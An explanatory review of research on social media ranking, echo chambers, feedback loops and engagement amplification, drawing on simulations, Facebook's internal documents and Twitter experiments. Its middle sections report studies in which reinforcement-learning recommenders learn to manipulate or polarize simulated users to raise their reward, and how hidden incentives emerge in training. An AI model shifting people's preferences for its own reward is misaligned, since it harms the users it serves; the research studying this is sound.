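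Distrust can have the same effect as a narrow feed. If the four people again have a tolerance of 0.45 and see every post, but each pair has learned to ignore the other, they still end up at 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who measured only their opinions couldn't tell whether distrust or the feed had divided them, though a wider feed would help only if the feed was the cause. Distrust can also arise without an algorithm, as it did with talk radio.

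Trust in insiders can also insulate a group. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) presents a model in which rapid sharing and a belief that the source is credible are enough to form echo chambers, even if users don't interact repeatedly or drop any contacts.

Most data on real networks record that people interacted, but not whether the interaction was friendly or hostile. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, consider this a basic flaw in earlier research and one reason studies seem to contradict one another. They used machine learning to separate hostile from friendly interactions in Twitter debates.

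### Facebook and Twitter against Reddit and Gab

If a platform's design affects how divided its users are, some platforms should be more divided than others. In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, the published successor to their 2020 paper, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated network that resembles Twitter. They analyzed more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million users. They estimated most users' politics from the news outlets those users linked to. For some Facebook topics, they instead used likes on pages for or against vaccines, or on pages about science or conspiracy theories. Then they checked whether each user's contacts leaned the same way.

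Cinelli and colleagues found that users on Facebook and Twitter split into groups with similar politics. Reddit and Gab each looked like a single community, leaning left on Reddit and right on Gab. The researchers also simulated a rumor spreading through each network like an infection. On Facebook and Twitter, it mostly reached people who shared the politics of whoever started it. On Reddit and Gab, who started it made no difference to the politics of the people it reached. Because the topics differed between platforms, the researchers also compared Facebook and Reddit on news alone, and Facebook was still more segregated.

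The researchers point out that Reddit lets users adjust how their feed is sorted, and suggest that feed algorithms like those of Facebook and Twitter favor echo chambers. But their comparison can't isolate the algorithms' effect. Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and the Twitter data came from June of that year, so most of the follows in it probably predate ranking. The researchers also measured ties between users differently across platforms, using follows on Twitter, replies on Reddit, and comments under the same post on Facebook and Gab. And they could estimate the politics of at least 90% of users in the Twitter and Facebook data, but no more than 20% in the Reddit and Gab data.

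Cinelli and colleagues also raise the possibility that Reddit and Gab look undivided because each is a single echo chamber, and the people who disagree are on other platforms. This is quite plausible for Gab. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2018) found that Gab hosted people whom other networks had banned, and that its readers rarely saw anything from the other political side.

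### A platform populated by language models

Nobody outside a company can rebuild a real platform to see which part causes its problems, so Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial one. They took 500 profiles from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. Each profile listed a person's age, income, religion, party and other details. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, expanded the profiles into short biographies and then played each user. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

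Every user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers. Showing strangers' posts because others have reposted them is a simple form of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as free of recommendation algorithms and engagement optimization.

Three familiar problems appeared. First, users divided by party, with about 92 of every 100 follows staying within a group (an average E-I index of −0.84). Second, attention was very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Third, more partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts, but this result is weak. The correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and it was close to zero in one of the five runs.

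Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to adopt, to find the most that each could achieve:

| Change to the platform | Most followers | Most reposts | Division by party and influence of partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | E-I index −0.84, slight advantage for partisans |
| Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | 57 | Division no lower, larger advantage for partisans |
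| Heavily reposted posts appear less | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect |
| The other party's posts appear more | 188 | 181 | Little effect |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts appear more | 168 | 180 | E-I index −0.74, much smaller advantage for partisans |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | Little effect |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little effect |

Showing strangers' posts newest first did the most to spread attention evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Being popular no longer made posts more visible and therefore more popular still. But partisan users gained influence, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones.

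Favoring empathetic and reasoned posts, an approach called bridging, reduced division the most. Even then, about 87% of follows stayed within a group, and one of the five unmodified runs reached the same figure by chance. Bridging also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. In an earlier simulation by Törnberg and others, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, a different bridging feed led to more constructive conversation between parties. The two results are compatible, since people can talk more politely without following one another.

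Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems come from the basic design of social media. People repost what stirs their emotions, reposts bring the original writers new followers, and the new follows determine what people see next. The newest-first run is the right test of whether this process needs ranking, because it removes the preference for popular posts. Users stayed just as divided in that run, which supports the conclusion about insulation. But inequality fell sharply, so popularity ranking had caused much of it.

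The simulated users may be stereotypes. A language model asked to play a Republican retiree draws on what people have written about Republican retirees, much of it by their opponents. If it plays partisans who never follow anyone from the other party, the simulation will divide by party no matter how the feed works, and remedies that might help real people will seem useless. Hiding the biographies doesn't remove this risk, because the model still writes each user's posts and chooses each user's follows in character.

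Larooij and Törnberg accept much of this. They acknowledge that the simulated users are black boxes that may have built-in biases, and they call their findings a starting point for research. They respond that they wanted to reproduce general patterns rather than exact behavior, and that two other language models gave the same broad results on the unmodified platform. The second point is not very reassuring, since different language models learn from much the same text and could share the same stereotypes. Tangermann (2025) reports in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* that Törnberg told Ars Technica the method is not a "perfect solution" but captures human behavior more plausibly than older simulations, whose users follow a few fixed rules.

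A more cautious use of the method is to screen remedies. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes simulated users as an inexpensive way to compare several remedies before testing any on people. Even then, if the simulated users are stereotyped, researchers could discard a remedy that would have worked.

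## Feedback loops and changes in what users want

On Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, popular posts became more visible and therefore more popular. In a feedback loop like this, a system's output changes the behavior it learns from. A recommender system can be part of two such loops at once.

In the data loop, people's tastes stay the same, but the system learns from clicks that its own earlier choices made possible. If it has never shown a woman any jazz, its logs contain no sign that she would enjoy it, so it keeps showing her other things. In the preference loop, what she sees changes what she wants. After a month of jazz she may want more jazz, and the logs record her new taste correctly. In both cases, an engineer reading the logs may see a user clicking on an ever narrower range of things. Showing some items at random would help with the data loop, because the logs would then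 include her responses to things the system had never shown her, but it wouldn't bring back tastes that the preference loop had changed.

### How luck becomes popularity

The simplest model of the data loop is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. Two equally good videos, A and B, start with one click each. Every new click goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far:

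probability that A gets the next click = A's clicks / (A's clicks + B's clicks)

The first new click is equally likely to go to A or B. If A gets it, A has two of the three clicks and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. So A gets the first two new clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. B gets both with the same probability, so the chance that they get one each is also 1/3.

The same is true after any number n of new clicks. The probability that A gets k of them in one particular order is k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, where k! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Every order has the same probability, because changing the order only rearranges the factors. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) possible orders, so the probability that A gets k clicks in any order is the product of the two expressions, which is 1/(n+1) for every k from 0 to n.

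A's share of the clicks eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Half the time, one of the two identical videos ends up with at least 75% of the clicks, and one time in five, one of them ends up with at least 90%. If each viewer had chosen by tossing a fair coin instead, both videos would almost certainly have between 45% and 55% after 1,000 clicks.

A's final share depends almost entirely on the early clicks. After 1,000 clicks, one more can move the share by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. If both videos start with ten clicks instead of one, A's final share falls between about 29% and 71% in 19 cases out of 20. A platform could therefore weaken the loop by showing each new video to a fair sample of viewers before its popularity affects its ranking. A platform could also make the loop much stronger than in the urn by showing people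 only the video with the most clicks. The first new click would then determine which video everyone saw from that point on.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Real songs and videos differ in quality, and each becomes a hit or a flop only once, so it is hard to tell how much of a hit's success is due to luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running eight copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

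The site randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight "worlds," where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

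The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in one column ordered by popularity, with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the inequality was greater with the popularity ranking. Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and the ranking again increased this difference. Unlike in the urn, quality still affected a song's success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

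Anyone who saw only one of these worlds might have found its hits easy to explain, since its listeners seemed to agree on which songs were good. The researchers suspect this is why experts are so bad at predicting hits. Even perfect knowledge of the songs and the listeners would not be enough to predict the hits, because the outcome depends partly on what the first few people happen to choose.

The experiment, run on a website called Music Lab, provides evidence about popularity ranking but not personalization, because everyone in a world saw the same download counts. In the second version, participants saw a song's rank and download count together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the song's position on the page from that of knowing others liked it. The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

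A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the loop by inverting the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the market as a whole did not stay inverted.

### Retraining on the system's own results

Personalized systems can also make people's choices too similar. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any effect had to come from the feedback loop. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item based on the system's ranking and her own imperfect sense of what she would enjoy.

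They compared four common ways of ranking items: by overall popularity, by how well an item's attributes fit the user's profile, by what the user's friends had chosen, and by patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they included a system that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by how much each user would enjoy them.

Some similarity is desirable, since people with the same tastes should end up with many of the same things. To find the excess, the researchers paired each user with the person the system considered most like her and measured the overlap in their choices with the Jaccard index:

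Jaccard index = items that both users chose / items that at least one of them chose

If two users have each chosen ten items and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then compared each pair's index with what it would have been under the ideal system.

When the systems trained only once, pairs of users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the systems retrained at every step, on choices they had already influenced, all four made pairs more similar than the ideal system did. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices the system had made most like their neighbors'.

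Randomly matched users also became more alike, especially under the popularity ranking. This is almost the opposite of a population splitting into camps, but Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system relying too heavily on its current model of its users may cause both majority tastes to crowd out minority ones and small groups to become more insular. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to correct for the system's influence raised enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity.

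The data loop also biases researchers' tests of new systems. If the test records come from a platform that ranks by popularity, a system that also favors popular items will look better than it is.

### Interests that feed on themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) allowed tastes to change. In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it, which can change each time she is shown the item. They call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. Weakly degenerate interest exceeds any given distance from that value at some point but may come back, while strongly degenerate interest eventually stays beyond any given distance.

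In the simplest version, each showing of the item changes interest by a fixed rule:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here k expresses how strongly interest feeds on itself, and b is a constant push. Unless k is zero, interest has a balance point at −b/k, where it stays constant. Each showing multiplies the distance from that point by 1 + k. If k is between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks and interest settles at the balance point. If k is above 0, interest moves away without limit. If k is below −2, it swings back and forth across the balance point, farther each time.

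Suppose that k is 0.5 and the balance point is 1. A user who starts at 2 moves to 2.5, then 3.25, then about 4.4. A user who starts at 0 moves to −0.5, then −1.25, then about −2.4. The system has shown both users the same item equally often, but one likes it more and more while the other increasingly dislikes it. If k were −0.5, their interests would instead move to 1.5 and 0.5, then to 1.25 and 0.75, and eventually converge on 1.

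Jiang and colleagues also prove a more general result that allows for chance in users' reactions. Suppose the system shows an item forever, and there is a level above which a user's interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Then interest will at some point pass any limit. To prove that it eventually stays beyond any limit, they add two conditions: no single showing can change interest by more than a fixed amount, and once interest is extreme, each showing must make it more extreme by at least some minimum amount on average.

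Whether an interest runs away depends on the user's psychology, since none of these conditions involves the ranking method. The recommender system mostly affects how fast it happens. In simulations with 100 items shown five at a time, every system that favored what users seemed to like soon narrowed both its recommendations and the users' strongest interests to about five items. Random recommendations also caused drift, but much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no single item had to appear forever.

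The simulations assumed that clicking on an item strengthens interest and ignoring it weakens interest. But people also get bored, and someone who has watched thirty videos about sourdough may never want to see another. In that case, k is negative and the interest doesn't grow or shrink without limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly, so researchers would need a good proxy for it before they could check how real users behave.

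### Russell's claim

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, stronger interest brought more clicks, and the system that did best in the long run was one that always showed the items that shifted users' interests fastest. The researchers had told that system which items those were. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a claim about real platforms in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which is about keeping artificial intelligence under human control. He argues that a system built to maximize clicks can do better by changing people than by serving them. In the passage, which Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell grants that these systems "aren't particularly intelligent," but he points out that they directly influence billions of people. The argument can be laid out in five premises, the last of which the passage leaves implicit:

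1. The system selects items to get as many clicks as possible.
2. What it shows people changes what they will click on later.
3. More predictable people give it more clicks.
4. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
5. Its training can discover which changes in people lead to more clicks.

If all five are true, the system will tend to push people toward political extremes, even though nobody intended it and the system has no political objective.

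The first premise is roughly right if "clicks" stands for engagement in general. Some evidence from real people supports the second. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite research in which seeing a fake news story made people more likely to think it accurate, and they presume this would also make people more interested in such stories.

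The third premise needs to be more precise, because a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks. The system benefits when a user's interest is concentrated on certain kinds of posts. Suppose one user clicks on 12% of the posts she sees from the left, the center and the right alike, and another clicks on 30% from the left and 3% from each of the others. Both average 12% across the three groups. But once the system can predict their clicks well, it can show the second user only posts from the left and raise her click rate to 30%, while the first user's rate stays at 12% whatever it shows her.

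This also weakens the link to politics in the fourth premise. A football fan can be as predictable as a partisan, so a system that gains from concentrated interests might just as well turn people into football fans. Whether it would push them toward political extremes depends on which interests are easiest to create and which have the most content available.

### Short-sighted systems and systems that plan

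The fifth premise depends on how the system is engineered. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the cooking videos she is shown but only 10% of the videos about a celebrity feud. After being shown ten feud videos, however, she would click on 60% of any further ones. A short-sighted system, which maximizes only the chance of the next click, would show her cooking every time and get an average of 9 clicks from 30 recommendations. A system that planned ahead could show her the feud videos instead, getting an average of one click from the first ten and twelve from the other twenty, for a total of 13. Changing her tastes produces more clicks only over 17 or more recommendations, so the system would have to plan at least that far ahead to favor it.

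Engineers can build such planning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, such as a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. A system with a γ of 0 is short-sighted. The weighted sum that ranks posts on X is short-sighted because it includes only the predicted responses to the post being ranked. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes long-term optimization as a growing trend and mentions work on it led by YouTube and Meta.

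A short-sighted system can still change what its users want, an effect called a preference shift. The cooking videos might make our user keener on cooking. But nothing in the system's objective favors the shifts that will bring in more clicks later.

### How a hidden incentive comes out

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that a system will be short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's results. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn that behavior, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A short-sighted recommender might get better results by changing its users, so the incentive is present, but the training method keeps it hidden.

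The test was a simple game that a program plays against its own past. In each round it can "defect," which gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary short-sighted programs did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now learned to give up the half point, even though the goal was the same and each program still trained only on its current reward. Programs that happened to cooperate had better conditions, so they scored higher and population-based training copied them.

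Something similar could happen at a company that uses only rankers optimized for short-term results. If the company tests several versions for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it is more likely to keep a version that happened to change users in ways that increased their engagement. The company is then selecting rankers for their effects over a month, even though each ranker is optimized over a shorter period.

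Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers whom the site served badly visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also shifted faster. A site's average reader can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind if the site drives away its moderate readers.

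The researchers proposed moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site. They also point out that the same incentive can arise wherever human feedback trains a system, which would include language models trained on users' ratings.

### Polarizing users by showing them the other side

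*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines when a system that plans ahead is manipulating its users. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence a user's opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. So a large change in a user's opinions isn't enough to show tampering, because the system might have made the same recommendations anyway.

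To see whether a system would learn to do this, they simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on an article from a left-wing source and a 10% chance for a centrist or right-wing one. The system made 30 recommendations to each user. Kasirzadeh and Evans also added a rule that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. They based this loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

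The system learned to exploit the rule with every user except the centrist. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though they got few clicks. After that, it took advantage of the users' stronger loyalty to the left. The system was polarizing these users during the second quarter, but someone who judged the feed by its variety would have approved of what it recommended then.

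Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a learning method that is mathematically guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, so their experiment shows that tampering was the best strategy in this small world. The methods that large platforms use have no such guarantee and might not find that strategy.

### Measuring a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect harmful shifts in users' preferences before a company releases a new system. They trained a model on past choices to predict how preferences would change under a system the users had not encountered, and tested the predictions on simulated users. The predictions were nearly as good as those of a model given the true rules of preference change.

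They also compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that plan ahead. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a planning system could score higher by leading users toward those preferences. A third system also planned ahead, but its objective included how well its recommendations suited the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items. The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

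| Judged by | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted system also changed users' preferences, though less. The added terms prevented most of the damage but reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

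Neither baseline is a perfect guide to which shifts are bad. If people come to love opera because a feed introduced them to it, judging by their original preferences counts this as a loss. A random feed is also an unrealistic model of how tastes develop naturally, since people don't choose what to read at random. The researchers know this, and suggest treating a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate.

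### How much rests on simulated users

Music Lab and its follow-up tested the data loop on real people, but the studies of incentives to change users relied on simulated ones. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues, recommendations change users, and some of those changes increase the system's reward. The results are good evidence that a training method can find such a change if one exists and is easy to find. They can't establish that real people are that easy to change, or that a planning system could learn how to change them from a real platform's noisy data. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured."

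Data from real users partly support the idea that feeds narrow or change people's behavior. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that the site recommended, and users engaged with, a narrower range of films over time. But people's tastes might have narrowed without the site. The field experiment on X mentioned earlier is better evidence of a lasting effect, because people who tried the ranked feed changed whom they followed. Still, that change could come from either loop. People may have discovered accounts they would always have liked, or their tastes may have changed.

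Testing Russell's whole claim would take a different experiment. A platform would have to randomly assign users to a short-sighted or a planning system and ask them about their interests outside the app, before and after. It would then check whether the planning system changed those interests more, and whether its extra engagement came from the people it had changed.

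## Whether engagement ranking amplifies divisive posts

It is easier to measure whether ranking by engagement shows people more divisive posts than they would otherwise see. But the answer depends on what they would otherwise see. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives to some content, compared with a stated baseline:

amplification = (exposure under the ranking / exposure under the baseline) − 1

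An amplification of 100% means twice the exposure, and a negative figure means less exposure than under the baseline.

Suppose a woman follows nine friends who each post once a day, and a pundit who posts eleven angry messages a day. A chronological feed would show her 20 posts, 55% of them angry, while her ranked feed is 30% angry. On the whole platform, only 10% of posts are angry, and she would say, if asked, that 20% is about right for her feed.

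| Baseline (invented example) | Angry posts under the baseline | Amplification of angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 55% | −45% |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 10% | +200% |
| What she says she wants | 20% | +50% |

Depending on the baseline, the company could truthfully say that its ranking nearly halves the anger she sees, and a critic that it triples it. None of these baselines is neutral. The chronological feed shows more of the pundit because the pundit posts so often, the random one doesn't reflect her choice of accounts, and her own answer may be more high-minded than her habits. The chronological feed is still useful for measuring what ranking adds to people's own choices of whom to follow.

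All three comparisons miss any effect ranking may have on what people post. If the pundit became angry because angry posts rank well, his angry posts appear in the chronological feed too. The best evidence that ranking can have this effect comes from Facebook.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they were likely to start. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was to have people connect more and consume less media in isolation. He explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported at the end of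 that month that changes to the feed had already cut that time by roughly 5%.

Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to leaked internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, Wall Street Journal). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people would eventually leave. The company's new point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

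Facebook's ranking gave an argument as many points as a friendly conversation. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

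BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so Peretti had a reason to criticize it, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed with much of what he said. They wrote that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The change also did some good. One memo reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. Still, many users the company surveyed that summer thought their feeds had become worse.

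Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to the change. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative as a result. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

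These are the parties' own accounts, and the parties have an incentive to blame the algorithm for their own nastiness. Outside data don't establish whether the algorithm was responsible. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, pointed out that this might have happened without the algorithm.

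If the parties were telling the truth, this was an emergent effect. Nobody at Facebook had set out to make Polish politics nastier, and no single recommendation would have revealed that a party was rewriting its posts to suit the formula. It wasn't entirely unforeseen, though. Facebook had already made emoji reactions worth five likes in 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, published in the Washington Post, that a staff member warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

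### The angry emoji and Facebook's later changes

One of the five new reactions was an angry face. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it when they disliked something, although clicking it led Facebook to show them more posts like it. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

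Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had given all the new reactions the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry." So "love" contributed far more points in total. But Facebook ranks posts individually, and a reaction that is rare overall can strongly affect the ranking of the posts that attract it.

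The company reversed course in stages:

| Date | Change at Facebook |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Emoji reactions fall from five times the value of a like to four |
| Spring 2020 | Political and health posts lose a boost for being likely to draw comments and shares as they pass down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions fall to 1.5 times the value of a like |
| September 2020 | The angry reaction falls to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to two |
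| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts |

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active on the site. This is some of the best evidence that the weights mattered, although Facebook changed other weights at about the same time.

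Some fixes took longer because they might have reduced engagement. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on them, proposed removing the reshare boost more widely in April 2020. She wrote afterward that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company knew about the side effect and was weighing it against engagement.

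Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions," and that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. That is true, but the company's researchers had made the smaller claim that the change rewarded angry and misleading posts on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage. He also conceded much of the researchers' point when he said that Facebook had made its 2021 change because the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

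### Politicians on Twitter

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, creating a long-running control group of a kind the Facebook documents lack. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample who had the ranked feed. The researchers, several of whom worked at Twitter, tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. They measured a party's reach as the number of users who saw at least one of its tweets.

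All the parties reached more people through the ranked feed, and some reached more than three times as many. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives were in power in Britain and in opposition in Canada.

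For individual politicians, however, there was no significant link between party and amplification. This is compatible with a difference between parties because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians she sees. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of every politician in two parties, from 100 users to 200. Party A's two politicians reach separate groups of 100 in the chronological feed but the same 200 people with ranking, so the party's reach stays at 200. Party B's two politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed but separate groups of 200 with ranking, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, a gain of 300%.

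Huszár and colleagues found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. For American news outlets, the results depended on which media-rating company's ratings the researchers used. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, but with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left gained least, at 10.5%.

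The true effects were probably larger than these figures, because users with chronological feeds still saw what users with ranked feeds had chosen to retweet. But a politician's party doesn't reliably indicate whether a post is divisive, since moderate and far-right politicians alike can post vicious attacks or photographs of village fairs. Researchers have to look at the posts themselves to find out whether ranking favors hostility.

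### Anger and hostility in the ranked feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together, without being told which was which. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author expressed, whether it was hostile to the other side if it was political, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

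In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues gave the results for political tweets as percentages:

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Express hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Come from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Come from the other side | 11% | 16% |

By the formula given earlier, ranking amplified angry political tweets by about 19% and hostile ones by about 21%. More than half the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry, so much of the anger came from the accounts people had chosen to follow. After reading the tweets Twitter had selected, participants felt somewhat worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own, though these feelings may not last.

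Participants might have misread the tone of the tweets, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge them, with broadly the same results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered one platform over two weeks. It also couldn't measure any effect of the ranking on what people write, because such an effect would have raised the level of anger in both feeds.

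As the last two rows of the table show, the ranked feed contained nearly 50% more tweets from the other political side than the unranked feed did, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. Participants still saw about three political tweets from their own side for each one from the other, mostly because of whom they followed. The result was different in a Facebook experiment that Milli and colleagues mention, where ranking increased content from both sides but increased content from the user's own side more.

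### Why replies can bring people what they dislike

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts X was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

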